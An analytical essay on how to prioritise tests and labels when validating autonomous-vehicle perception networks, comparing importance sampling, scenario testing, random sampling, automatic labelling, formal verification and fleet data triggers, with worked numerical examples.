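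However, the classifiers in this comparison misclassified between 5% and 43% of their images. If a network is wrong once in 10,000 images, a set of 200 labelled images chosen by any of these methods will usually include none that the network got wrong, unless the score is extremely good.

### Making crashes more frequent

Crashes are far rarer than prediction errors, but a simulator can make them more frequent. In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023) did this by changing how the other cars drive. These cars usually drive as they would in ordinary traffic, but at selected moments a neural network makes one of them much more likely than a real driver to do something dangerous, such as cutting in front of the tested car.

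The researchers then weight each crash by a likelihood ratio, the probability of that sequence of manoeuvres in ordinary traffic divided by its probability in the test. Suppose a driver would cut in at a given moment once in 10,000 times in ordinary traffic, but once in ten in the test. If the tested car then crashes, that counts as a thousandth of a crash. If the crash involved two such manoeuvres, the ratios multiply, and it counts as a millionth. This method, called importance sampling, follows the same logic as weighting an image by its chance of selection.

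The network that picks the dangerous moments was hard to train because almost nothing in ordinary driving is relevant to a crash. The researchers therefore removed the uneventful moments from its training data. In one experiment, the network failed to learn to cause crashes when trained on all the data, but succeeded when trained on the 0.7% of time steps that remained after this removal.

In the basic test, a simulated car drove 400 metres on a two-lane highway. In ordinary traffic it crashed about once in 6.3 million tests, and among the more dangerous drivers about once in 310. Feng and colleagues calculated that it would take 190 million tests in ordinary traffic to estimate the crash rate to within 30%, while their method took 91,000 on average. That is about 23,000 miles instead of 47 million, or 2,100 times less driving.

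Accelerated testing made crashes 20,000 times as frequent, but the number of tests needed fell only about 2,000-fold. Ordinary traffic would produce about 30 crashes in 190 million tests, while the accelerated version produces about 290 in 91,000. The accelerated version needs more crashes because their weights vary widely, so a few can dominate the estimate.

The method should also help when a developer changes its software, and it is much easier to reuse than a list of roads that one network failed on. The weights depend on how the other cars behave, so they remain correct for a different tested car. When the researchers tested a second driving model in the same simulated traffic without retraining anything, the estimate was still accurate and needed about a thousand times fewer tests.

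Feng and colleagues then put a real car on two test tracks and surrounded it with simulated traffic. They report that, across all their experiments, the method reduced the testing needed by a factor of between a thousand and a hundred thousand. Michigan Engineering (2023), which publicised the work for the university, says the method makes testing much cheaper. The car's cameras can't see the simulated traffic, so the track tests are better evidence of how the software reacts to other cars than of how well it recognises them.

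All the estimates also depend on the model of ordinary traffic. Feng and colleagues call their results unbiased, meaning that the accelerated test gives the same crash rate, on average, as their simulation of ordinary traffic. They built that simulation from recordings of real driving and assume that it represents real traffic. If real drivers cut in three times as often as the model's drivers, each crash caused by a single cut-in should count three times as much. Running more tests would make the estimate more precise but would not correct this error.

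A manoeuvre that has zero probability in the model is an even bigger problem. If no car in the model ever drives the wrong way down a highway, the estimate leaves out crashes caused by wrong-way driving, however often they happen in reality. These crashes have no chance of being selected, just like images ranked too low for anyone to inspect.

### What a set of scenarios leaves unknown

Many developers and researchers prefer to test a car in scenarios chosen for their difficulty. According to *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025), the research community widely accepts this as more efficient than driving long distances on the road. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues, 2025) argues that such tests cannot yet show how much risk remains, or when a team has tested enough.

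To turn scenario results into a failure rate, a team has to weight them by how often each kind of scenario occurs:

failure rate = sum of (failure rate in a kind of scenario × its share of real driving).

This is the same calculation as in the example with two groups of images, except that the team could count the images in each group and nobody has a comparable count of driving situations. Suppose a car fails in 5% of tests in which a pedestrian stops halfway across the road. This situation adds 50 failures per million scenarios if it makes up one in 1,000 of the scenarios the car meets, but only 5 if it makes up one in 10,000. Each situation's share of scenarios also changes when a city builds new roads or starts roadworks.

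A team might test every combination of speed, distance and weather in its plan and still not know how often the car will crash, because the plan does not include how common each combination is. The number of combinations also depends on arbitrary choices, such as whether to test speeds in steps of 5 or 10 kilometres per hour.

Zhao and colleagues also question whether difficult scenarios are always better for finding the faults that matter. They cite a study of large IBM systems in which more than 60% of the faults each caused a failure about once in 5,000 years of use. Repairing many such faults may improve safety less than repairing one that causes a failure every five years. This argument is weaker for a large fleet, because 5,000 cars in constant use would together encounter each such fault about once a year.

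They compare the two approaches with a simple model in which the software has a single fault and the team repairs it once a test reveals it. For example, suppose a team can run 10,000 tests and has defined 100 kinds of scenario. The fault causes failures in 1% of tests of one kind and in none of the others. If the team tests all kinds equally, it runs 100 tests of the affected kind and has a 37% chance of missing the fault. The table compares this with drawing scenarios at random according to how often they occur on the road.

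| Share of driving in which the fault can appear | Chance of missing it with equal testing | Chance of missing it with random testing |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 37% | 90% |
| 10% | 37% | less than 0.01% |

Equal testing is much better at finding the fault in the rare situation, while random testing is much better at finding the fault in the common situation. A fault in the common situation causes a hundred times as many failures on the road, so missing it does more harm. Zhao and colleagues conclude that neither approach is always better. A team can use both by reserving some tests for a random sample of ordinary driving and spending the rest on difficult scenarios.

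Since teams run most scenarios in simulation, they need to know how closely a simulated failure rate matches the real one. Zhao and colleagues propose a check and illustrate it with invented numbers. A car has 17 near misses in 500 scenarios on the road (3.4%) and 45 in 2,000 simulated ones (2.25%). The team wants to be 95% confident that the two estimates agree to within 2 percentage points, but the calculation gives only 83% confidence. After the team improves the simulator, the car has 58 near misses in 2,000 simulated scenarios (2.9%), and the simulator passes the check.

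The team then simulates 50,000 scenarios and estimates that the near-miss rate in the simulator is between 2.7% and 3.0%. If the real rate can differ from the simulated rate by the permitted 2 percentage points, it could be anywhere from about 0.7% to 5%.

The check is almost useless for rare failures. If crashes happen once in a million scenarios, 500 road tests will almost certainly contain none, and any simulator that also produces almost none will pass. The simulated and real cars can also fail at similar rates but in quite different ways. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge these limits and say that a team also needs evidence about the quality of the simulator's physical models and how carefully its developers built it. If that evidence justified confidence that the real car is no worse than the simulated one, an assessor could count some of the simulated driving towards the real car's record,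 using a method that Zhao and colleagues developed in 2020 for software updates.

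## Is prioritising tests necessary for feasible field testing, and is it enough?

The argument for prioritising tests has three premises:

1. There are more possible tests than the budget allows.
2. Failures are rare and unevenly spread among the tests.
3. A cheap signal shows where failures are more likely.

If all three hold, a team that uses this signal to order its tests will find more failures for the same money. The uneven spread of failures matters as much as their rarity, because if every recording were equally likely to contain a failure, no order could do better than a random one.

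Byun and colleagues apply this argument to labelling. They write that inputs for a DNN are abundant and easy to collect, but the correct outputs usually cost much more to obtain, so testers should label the inputs most likely to expose a weakness. Feng and colleagues give the example of ImageNet, a collection of millions of images that more than 49,000 workers in 167 countries spent about nine years labelling. Lou and colleagues extend the argument to driving. By their calculation, it takes at least 10 million hours of driving to show that a car fails catastrophically no more than once in 10 million hours, and a simulator running at ten times real speed would still take a million hours. They call test selection and prioritisation a "promising direction" for speeding up testing.

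All three groups conclude that ordering tests helps, which is a fairly weak claim. The stronger claim, that field testing is infeasible without prioritisation, also requires that testers who don't prioritise find too little and that nothing else can make up the difference. *Simple Techniques Work Surprisingly Well for Neural Network Test Prioritization* comes closest to this claim with the remark that improving a model with data from its users "becomes quickly infeasible as large scales are reached", but that is about improving a network, not testing it.

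The figure of 10 million hours doesn't support the strong claim either, because it is the amount of driving needed to measure a very low failure rate. Skipping the uneventful parts of highway recordings, as Lou and colleagues suggest, would expose faults sooner but would not by itself reduce that amount.

### How far random sampling goes

Random sampling needs no signal for ranking tests, and it is often sufficient for measuring common failures. For example, Waymo's injury crash rate comes from ordinary driving without ranking. Crashes are also hard to overlook, so nobody had to search the recordings for them.

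The amount of labelling needed to find prediction errors by random sampling depends on how rare the errors are. Suppose a team wants ten examples of one kind of error to investigate its cause, and its ten labellers check 9,600 images a day.

| How often the error occurs | Random images needed for ten examples | Time for ten people |
|---|---|---|
| 1 image in 1,000 | 10,000 | 1 day |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 million | 5 months |
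| 1 in 10 million | 100 million | 42 years |

Waymo's recordings indicate how rare unusual situations are in real driving. For *WOD-E2E*, Xu, Lin and colleagues (2025) searched logs covering 6,391,012 miles for difficult situations, such as animals or furniture on the road. Their rules, combined with AI models that process both images and text, picked out 6,888 miles, or 0.1%. Human reviewers kept 30% of these, or about one mile in 3,100 of the original total.

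At an average of 25 miles per hour, one person would need 128 years of full-time work to watch all the recordings, but only seven weeks to watch the 6,888 miles. A random sample of 6,888 miles would contain about two miles of the situations the researchers wanted.

However, these are difficult situations, not failures, and the software may cope with most of them. Xu and colleagues also don't report checking a sample of the 99.9% they discarded, so difficult situations may be more common than their figure suggests. Their rules use labels that other software produced, so a rule about pedestrians can't pick out a pedestrian whom that software missed.

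The share also depends on what counts as difficult. Motional, a developer of self-driving cars, selected 105 hours of unusual situations (about 1%) from 10,000 hours of human driving.

### Labels from larger models

If computers could label every image reliably, nobody would have to choose which ones to label. *Auto-Labeling Data for Object Detection* (2025) compares the cost of labelling the training images of four collections, one of which shows driving scenes. It reports that a computer labelled them all in 1.27 hours for $1.18, while people would need 6,703 hours and cost $124,092.54.

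The paper's figures for accuracy per dollar imply that detectors trained on the automatic labels scored about 0.38 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.44 for those trained on human labels. That is a small loss for such a large saving, and the paper describes the method as viable for two collections of everyday photographs and similar uses.

Labels for testing have to meet a higher standard than labels for training. In the same experiments, the settings whose labels had the highest precision produced the worst detectors, so the most accurate labels are not necessarily the best for training. Precision is the share of the computer's boxes that match a human one, and the computer can score well by leaving out doubtful objects. In a test, leaving out a pedestrian would hide the error the test should reveal.

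Still, automatic labels can narrow the search. Suppose a car's network is wrong on 100 of 100,000 images, and a larger model is wrong on 1,000 others. Their outputs differ on 1,100 images, which one person can check in about nine hours, compared with 833 hours for all 100,000. But the 1,100 don't include images on which both models make the same mistake, for example because neither recognises a wheelchair user.

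The larger model may sometimes be more accurate than a person. *Improving 3D Labeling in Self-Driving by Inferring Vehicle Information* (2026) describes a model that is instructed to consider a vehicle's generation and any modifications when inferring its dimensions. For vehicles partly hidden from the sensors, the inferred dimensions could be more accurate than those in the first labels people made with the help of lidar.

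People still do some of the work at companies that use such models. *Towards Autopilot Labeling for Short Video Content Governance* (2026), a study of moderation on a video platform, reports that automatic labelling reduced human work by 27%, 52% and 85% for three kinds of problem. Results improved when one model labelled the clear cases and passed the uncertain ones to a more capable model. DeepGini also selects the cases where a model is uncertain, but a person checks them.

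Automatic labelling is the most serious challenge to the strong claim because it makes a rough check of every image practical. The team still has to choose, but it does so later, when it decides which automatic labels people should check.

### What a proof can cover

Formal verification proves that a network has a certain property for every input in a defined set, such as all slightly brighter or darker versions of one image. One method calculates the range of values that each neuron can take. If a neuron computes 2x − y + 1, where x lies between 0.4 and 0.6 and y between 0.1 and 0.3, its output lies between 1.5 and 2.1. The method uses the ranges from each layer to calculate those of the next, until it reaches the output. If the lowest possible score for "pedestrian" is above the highest possible score for every other class, the network will predict "pedestrian" for every version of the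 image.

In a large network, the ranges widen from layer to layer until they are too wide to prove anything. More exact methods split the calculation into cases, for instance by whether a neuron is on or off. Just 30 such neurons can produce more than a billion combinations. Byun and colleagues wrote in 2019 that the difficulty of scaling to larger models often hampers formal verification, and that testing remains the most practical approach.

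Verification tools have improved since then, but even with faster tools, engineers would still have to decide which property to prove. Willers, Sudholt and colleagues (2020), in *Safety Concerns and Mitigation Approaches Regarding the Use of Deep Learning*, point out that nobody can specify what pedestrians look like in all their variety. Engineers can instead specify that small changes to a particular image should not change the network's answer. They then have to choose the images, and someone has to label them, because a network can give the same wrong answer for every version of an image.

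Exact rules are easier to apply to a planned path than to an image. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes a separate onboard system that checks every proposed path against physical limits and traffic laws. The system runs these checks during the drive and doesn't provide a proof in advance. It also can't keep the car away from a pedestrian the sensors and networks have missed.

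### How fleets choose what to keep

Reis, Henle and colleagues (2026), in *From Big Data to Fast Data*, argue that the vehicle should select which data to keep, because recording everything is infeasible. They describe several kinds of trigger. A simple rule starts a recording when a signal such as deceleration passes a threshold. A semantic trigger starts one when it detects particular content, such as an object or an image that matches a written description. An error-based trigger starts one when what happened differs from what the system predicted.

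These triggers evaluate each moment on its own. Reis and colleagues contrast them with triggers that also depend on what the company has already collected. With the second kind, a car could skip another recording of an empty motorway but keep the company's first recording of a horse-drawn carriage.

The choice has to be quick because, according to *A Domain-Specific Language for LLM-Driven Trigger Generation in Multimodal Data Collection* (2026), triggers must run on the car's own hardware while it drives, which favours simple rules. Developers' needs also change as they discover new situations or add software, so the paper proposes using a language model to turn a developer's request into a trigger that the car can run.

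Tesla was the first company to explicitly propose selecting data on mass-produced cars, according to *An Overview about Emerging Technologies of Autonomous Driving* (2023). Its method, called shadow mode, runs new software silently in customers' cars. A large difference between what the software would have done and what the driver did can trigger an upload.

*Expanding the Classical V-Model for the Development of Complex Systems Incorporating AI* (2025) reports that Tesla has written more than 200 triggers for discrepancies in the predicted position, speed and acceleration of surrounding objects. Some of these predictions can be checked without a human label. If the software predicts that the car ahead will be 30 metres away in one second, the sensors can measure the distance one second later. Comparing the software with the driver is less conclusive, because the driver may have made the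 mistake.

Silent comparison can also produce many false alarms. *Arguing Machines* (2017) used disagreement between two driving systems to predict transfers of control between the car and its driver, with 90.4% accuracy. Suppose that one stretch of driving in 1,000 led to a transfer, and that the predictions were equally accurate for stretches that did and didn't. Out of 100,000 stretches, the comparison would flag about 90 of the 100 that led to a transfer, along with about 9,600 others. A flagged stretch would be about nine times as likely as a random one to lead to a transfer, but about 99% of flagged stretches would be false alarms.

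More sorting follows the upload. Mobileye's *Diagnosing the long tail* (2026) says that the company receives daily uploads from more than 8 million vehicles. If each sent one minute a day, watching it all would take nearly 17,000 people working full time. Mobileye instead uses a system called Meteor. In one example, Meteor finds an obstacle that the driving software missed and hypothesises that the software underrates small, low objects that blend into the road. It then searches the recordings for similar scenes to test this.

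Waymo uses a model called the Critic to examine the millions of miles its cars drive each week, so that engineers can concentrate on the hardest cases. After the Critic flags driving that needs improvement, automatic labellers sort the data and engineers retrain the software. *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (2025) adds that the flagged cases go into a simulator for further training.

Waymo says that without a good Critic, the driving software risks "grading its own homework". However, Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI for Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes the driving software, the simulator and the Critic as parts of one system built around a single foundation model, so the Critic could share some of the software's blind spots. Neither Waymo nor Mobileye reports in these accounts how many failures its system misses. In *RefAV*, Davidson, Ramanan and Peri still call finding safety-critical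 situations in unsorted driving logs a significant challenge.

These companies' practice supports only part of the strong claim. They can't look at everything, but random selection would solve the storage problem just as well. They use triggers and critics because a random selection would contain too few of the situations they need. Many triggers also select recordings without ranking them. It is more defensible to conclude that a large fleet cannot feasibly find its rare failures without some informed choice of what to examine, and that a ranked list is one way to make that choice.

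### Problems that nobody thought to look for

Prioritised tests can miss problems that their designers did not foresee. Willers and colleagues at the car supplier Bosch write that developers can identify unknown and unpredictable problems only "by chance". They conclude that developers also need to collect field data at random, within a plan that covers the weather, roads and objects the car will meet.

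"Only by chance" is probably too strong, because a hard-braking trigger works even if nobody foresaw the reason for braking. A disagreement between two networks can also reveal a problem that neither developer had considered.

But some problems leave no such trace. Suppose a network confidently misses a pedestrian standing on the pavement, the previous version missed her too, and the driver has no reason to brake. No trigger fires, and any ranking that puts the least confident predictions first will put this image at the bottom. The car drives past safely, but the network may also miss a similar pedestrian who steps into the road. If a random sample includes the image, a person reviewing it will see the mistake at once.

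Willers and colleagues acknowledge that capturing rare critical situations by random sampling would take a practically impossible amount of driving. If an unknown problem affects one image in 10,000, a random sample of 9,600 images has a 62% chance of including it, but the chance falls to 0.1% if the problem affects one in 10 million. Willers and colleagues therefore recommend combining random field data with targeted tests of known difficulties, such as a dirty windscreen.

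Waymo says it is impossible to find every edge case on the road and uses simulation to discover some of the rarest ones first. Reis and colleagues are less optimistic, rating real driving data as limited in its coverage of rare events and both simulation and AI-generated data as poor. A simulator can produce many variations of a known danger, but it may leave out objects its designers never imagined.

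Mobileye's Meteor looks for failures that recur and deliberately leaves out "black swan" events, which are combinations of conditions so unusual that the company sees no realistic way to train for them. This makes sense for repairs, because engineers learn little from an event that will never happen again. But an estimate of risk would have to include these events, because a thousand different events that each happen once can cause as many crashes as one event that happens a thousand times.

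### Likely errors and dangerous errors

A team can also find many errors and still miss the ones that matter. Willers and colleagues give the example of a car travelling at 30 kilometres per hour that fails to detect a pedestrian 500 metres away. The car would need a minute to reach her, so the error would almost certainly do no harm. Yet the usual measures count it the same as failing to detect someone directly in front of the car.

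Time matters as well as distance, because missing a pedestrian in several consecutive frames is much more serious than missing one in a single frame. Willers and colleagues therefore want measures that focus on safety-relevant objects and treat an error as less serious when the network's reported confidence is low, since the car can then rely on other sensors.

A ranking could account for this by multiplying the chance of an error by the harm it might do. The numbers below are invented, with harm on a scale from 0 to 1.

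| Object | Chance of error | Harm | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian 500 metres away | 0.60 | 0.01 | 0.006 |
| Parked car beside the lane | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.030 |
| Pedestrian 15 metres ahead | 0.05 | 1.00 | 0.050 |

Ranking by chance of error puts the distant pedestrian first, while ranking by the product puts her last. Byun et al. and Feng et al. rank only by signs of likely error, so their good results don't show whether the dangerous errors come early in the ranking.

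Harm is difficult to estimate automatically because the estimate usually depends on the same perception that the test is meant to check. For instance, time to collision is the distance to an object divided by the car's approach speed, so the car first has to detect the object. Xu and colleagues note that time to collision is also hard to measure for something without a fixed shape, such as a flock of birds.

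Experts can also judge the driving itself. For a critical moment in a recording, they rate three possible paths over the next five seconds from 0 to 10. The software is then scored on how closely its own path matches the ones they preferred. This method can reward a car for leaving the road to avoid a collision, which other measures would penalise heavily. It ranks decisions by how bad they were rather than by how likely an error is. However, it needs human ratings first, so it can't sort millions of unseen recordings on its own.

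Waymo's Critic, which needs no new rating for each recording, looks for problems ranging from unsafe driving and traffic violations to uncomfortable braking. Waymo does not explain how it weights these problems. The weights matter for a safety test because uncomfortable braking is much more common than a near miss and could easily fill the list.

### Dividing a month's labels

Suppose ten people label 9,600 images a day from a fleet of thirty cars. The network is wrong on one image in 1,000, and on one in ten of the images that a ranking puts near the top. Ten engineers need ten minutes to look into each error, so they can handle 480 errors a day. The team could divide its labels like this:

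| How the team chooses the images | Images a day | Errors expected |
|---|---|---|
| Ranked by chance of error and possible harm | 3,600 | 360 |
| Camera network disagrees with lidar or neighbouring frames | 1,200 | 120 |
| Random | 4,800 | 5 |

The first two groups together supply as many errors as the engineers can handle. Using all 9,600 labels on ranked images might nearly double the number of errors found, but the engineers would have no time for the extra ones. The 1,200 images with disagreements are meant to catch objects that the network confidently misses. The share of errors in this group is a guess, so the team should adjust the group's size after a few days.

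The random half finds few errors, but it is the only part that reflects ordinary driving without correction. Over 20 working days it comes to 96,000 images with about 96 errors, enough to estimate the error rate to within 20%. If a kind of error never appears in these images, it probably affects fewer than one image in 32,000.

The team can also use the 96 random errors to check the ranking, by looking up where it placed each one. If 30 of them are in the bottom half of the list, nearly a third of all errors are probably in inputs that the ranked samples will never include.

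Engineers have to draw the random images from the whole drive, not from the images the triggers saved. This takes very little storage, because each of the thirty cars needs to keep only 160 random images a day, or about 80 megabytes at half a megabyte per image. If engineers use these images to retrain the network, they need new ones to measure the next version, because a network usually does better on images it was trained on.

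The best split between random and ranked images changes as the network improves. Suppose the network gets only one image in 10,000 wrong, and one in 40 of the ranked images. The 4,800 labels spent on ranked images would then yield only 120 errors a day, and the engineers would have time for more. Moving 2,400 labels from the random half to the ranked images would raise this to 180. But the team would then need 400 working days to find 96 errors in its random sample, so it should move those labels back when it has to decide whether to release the software.
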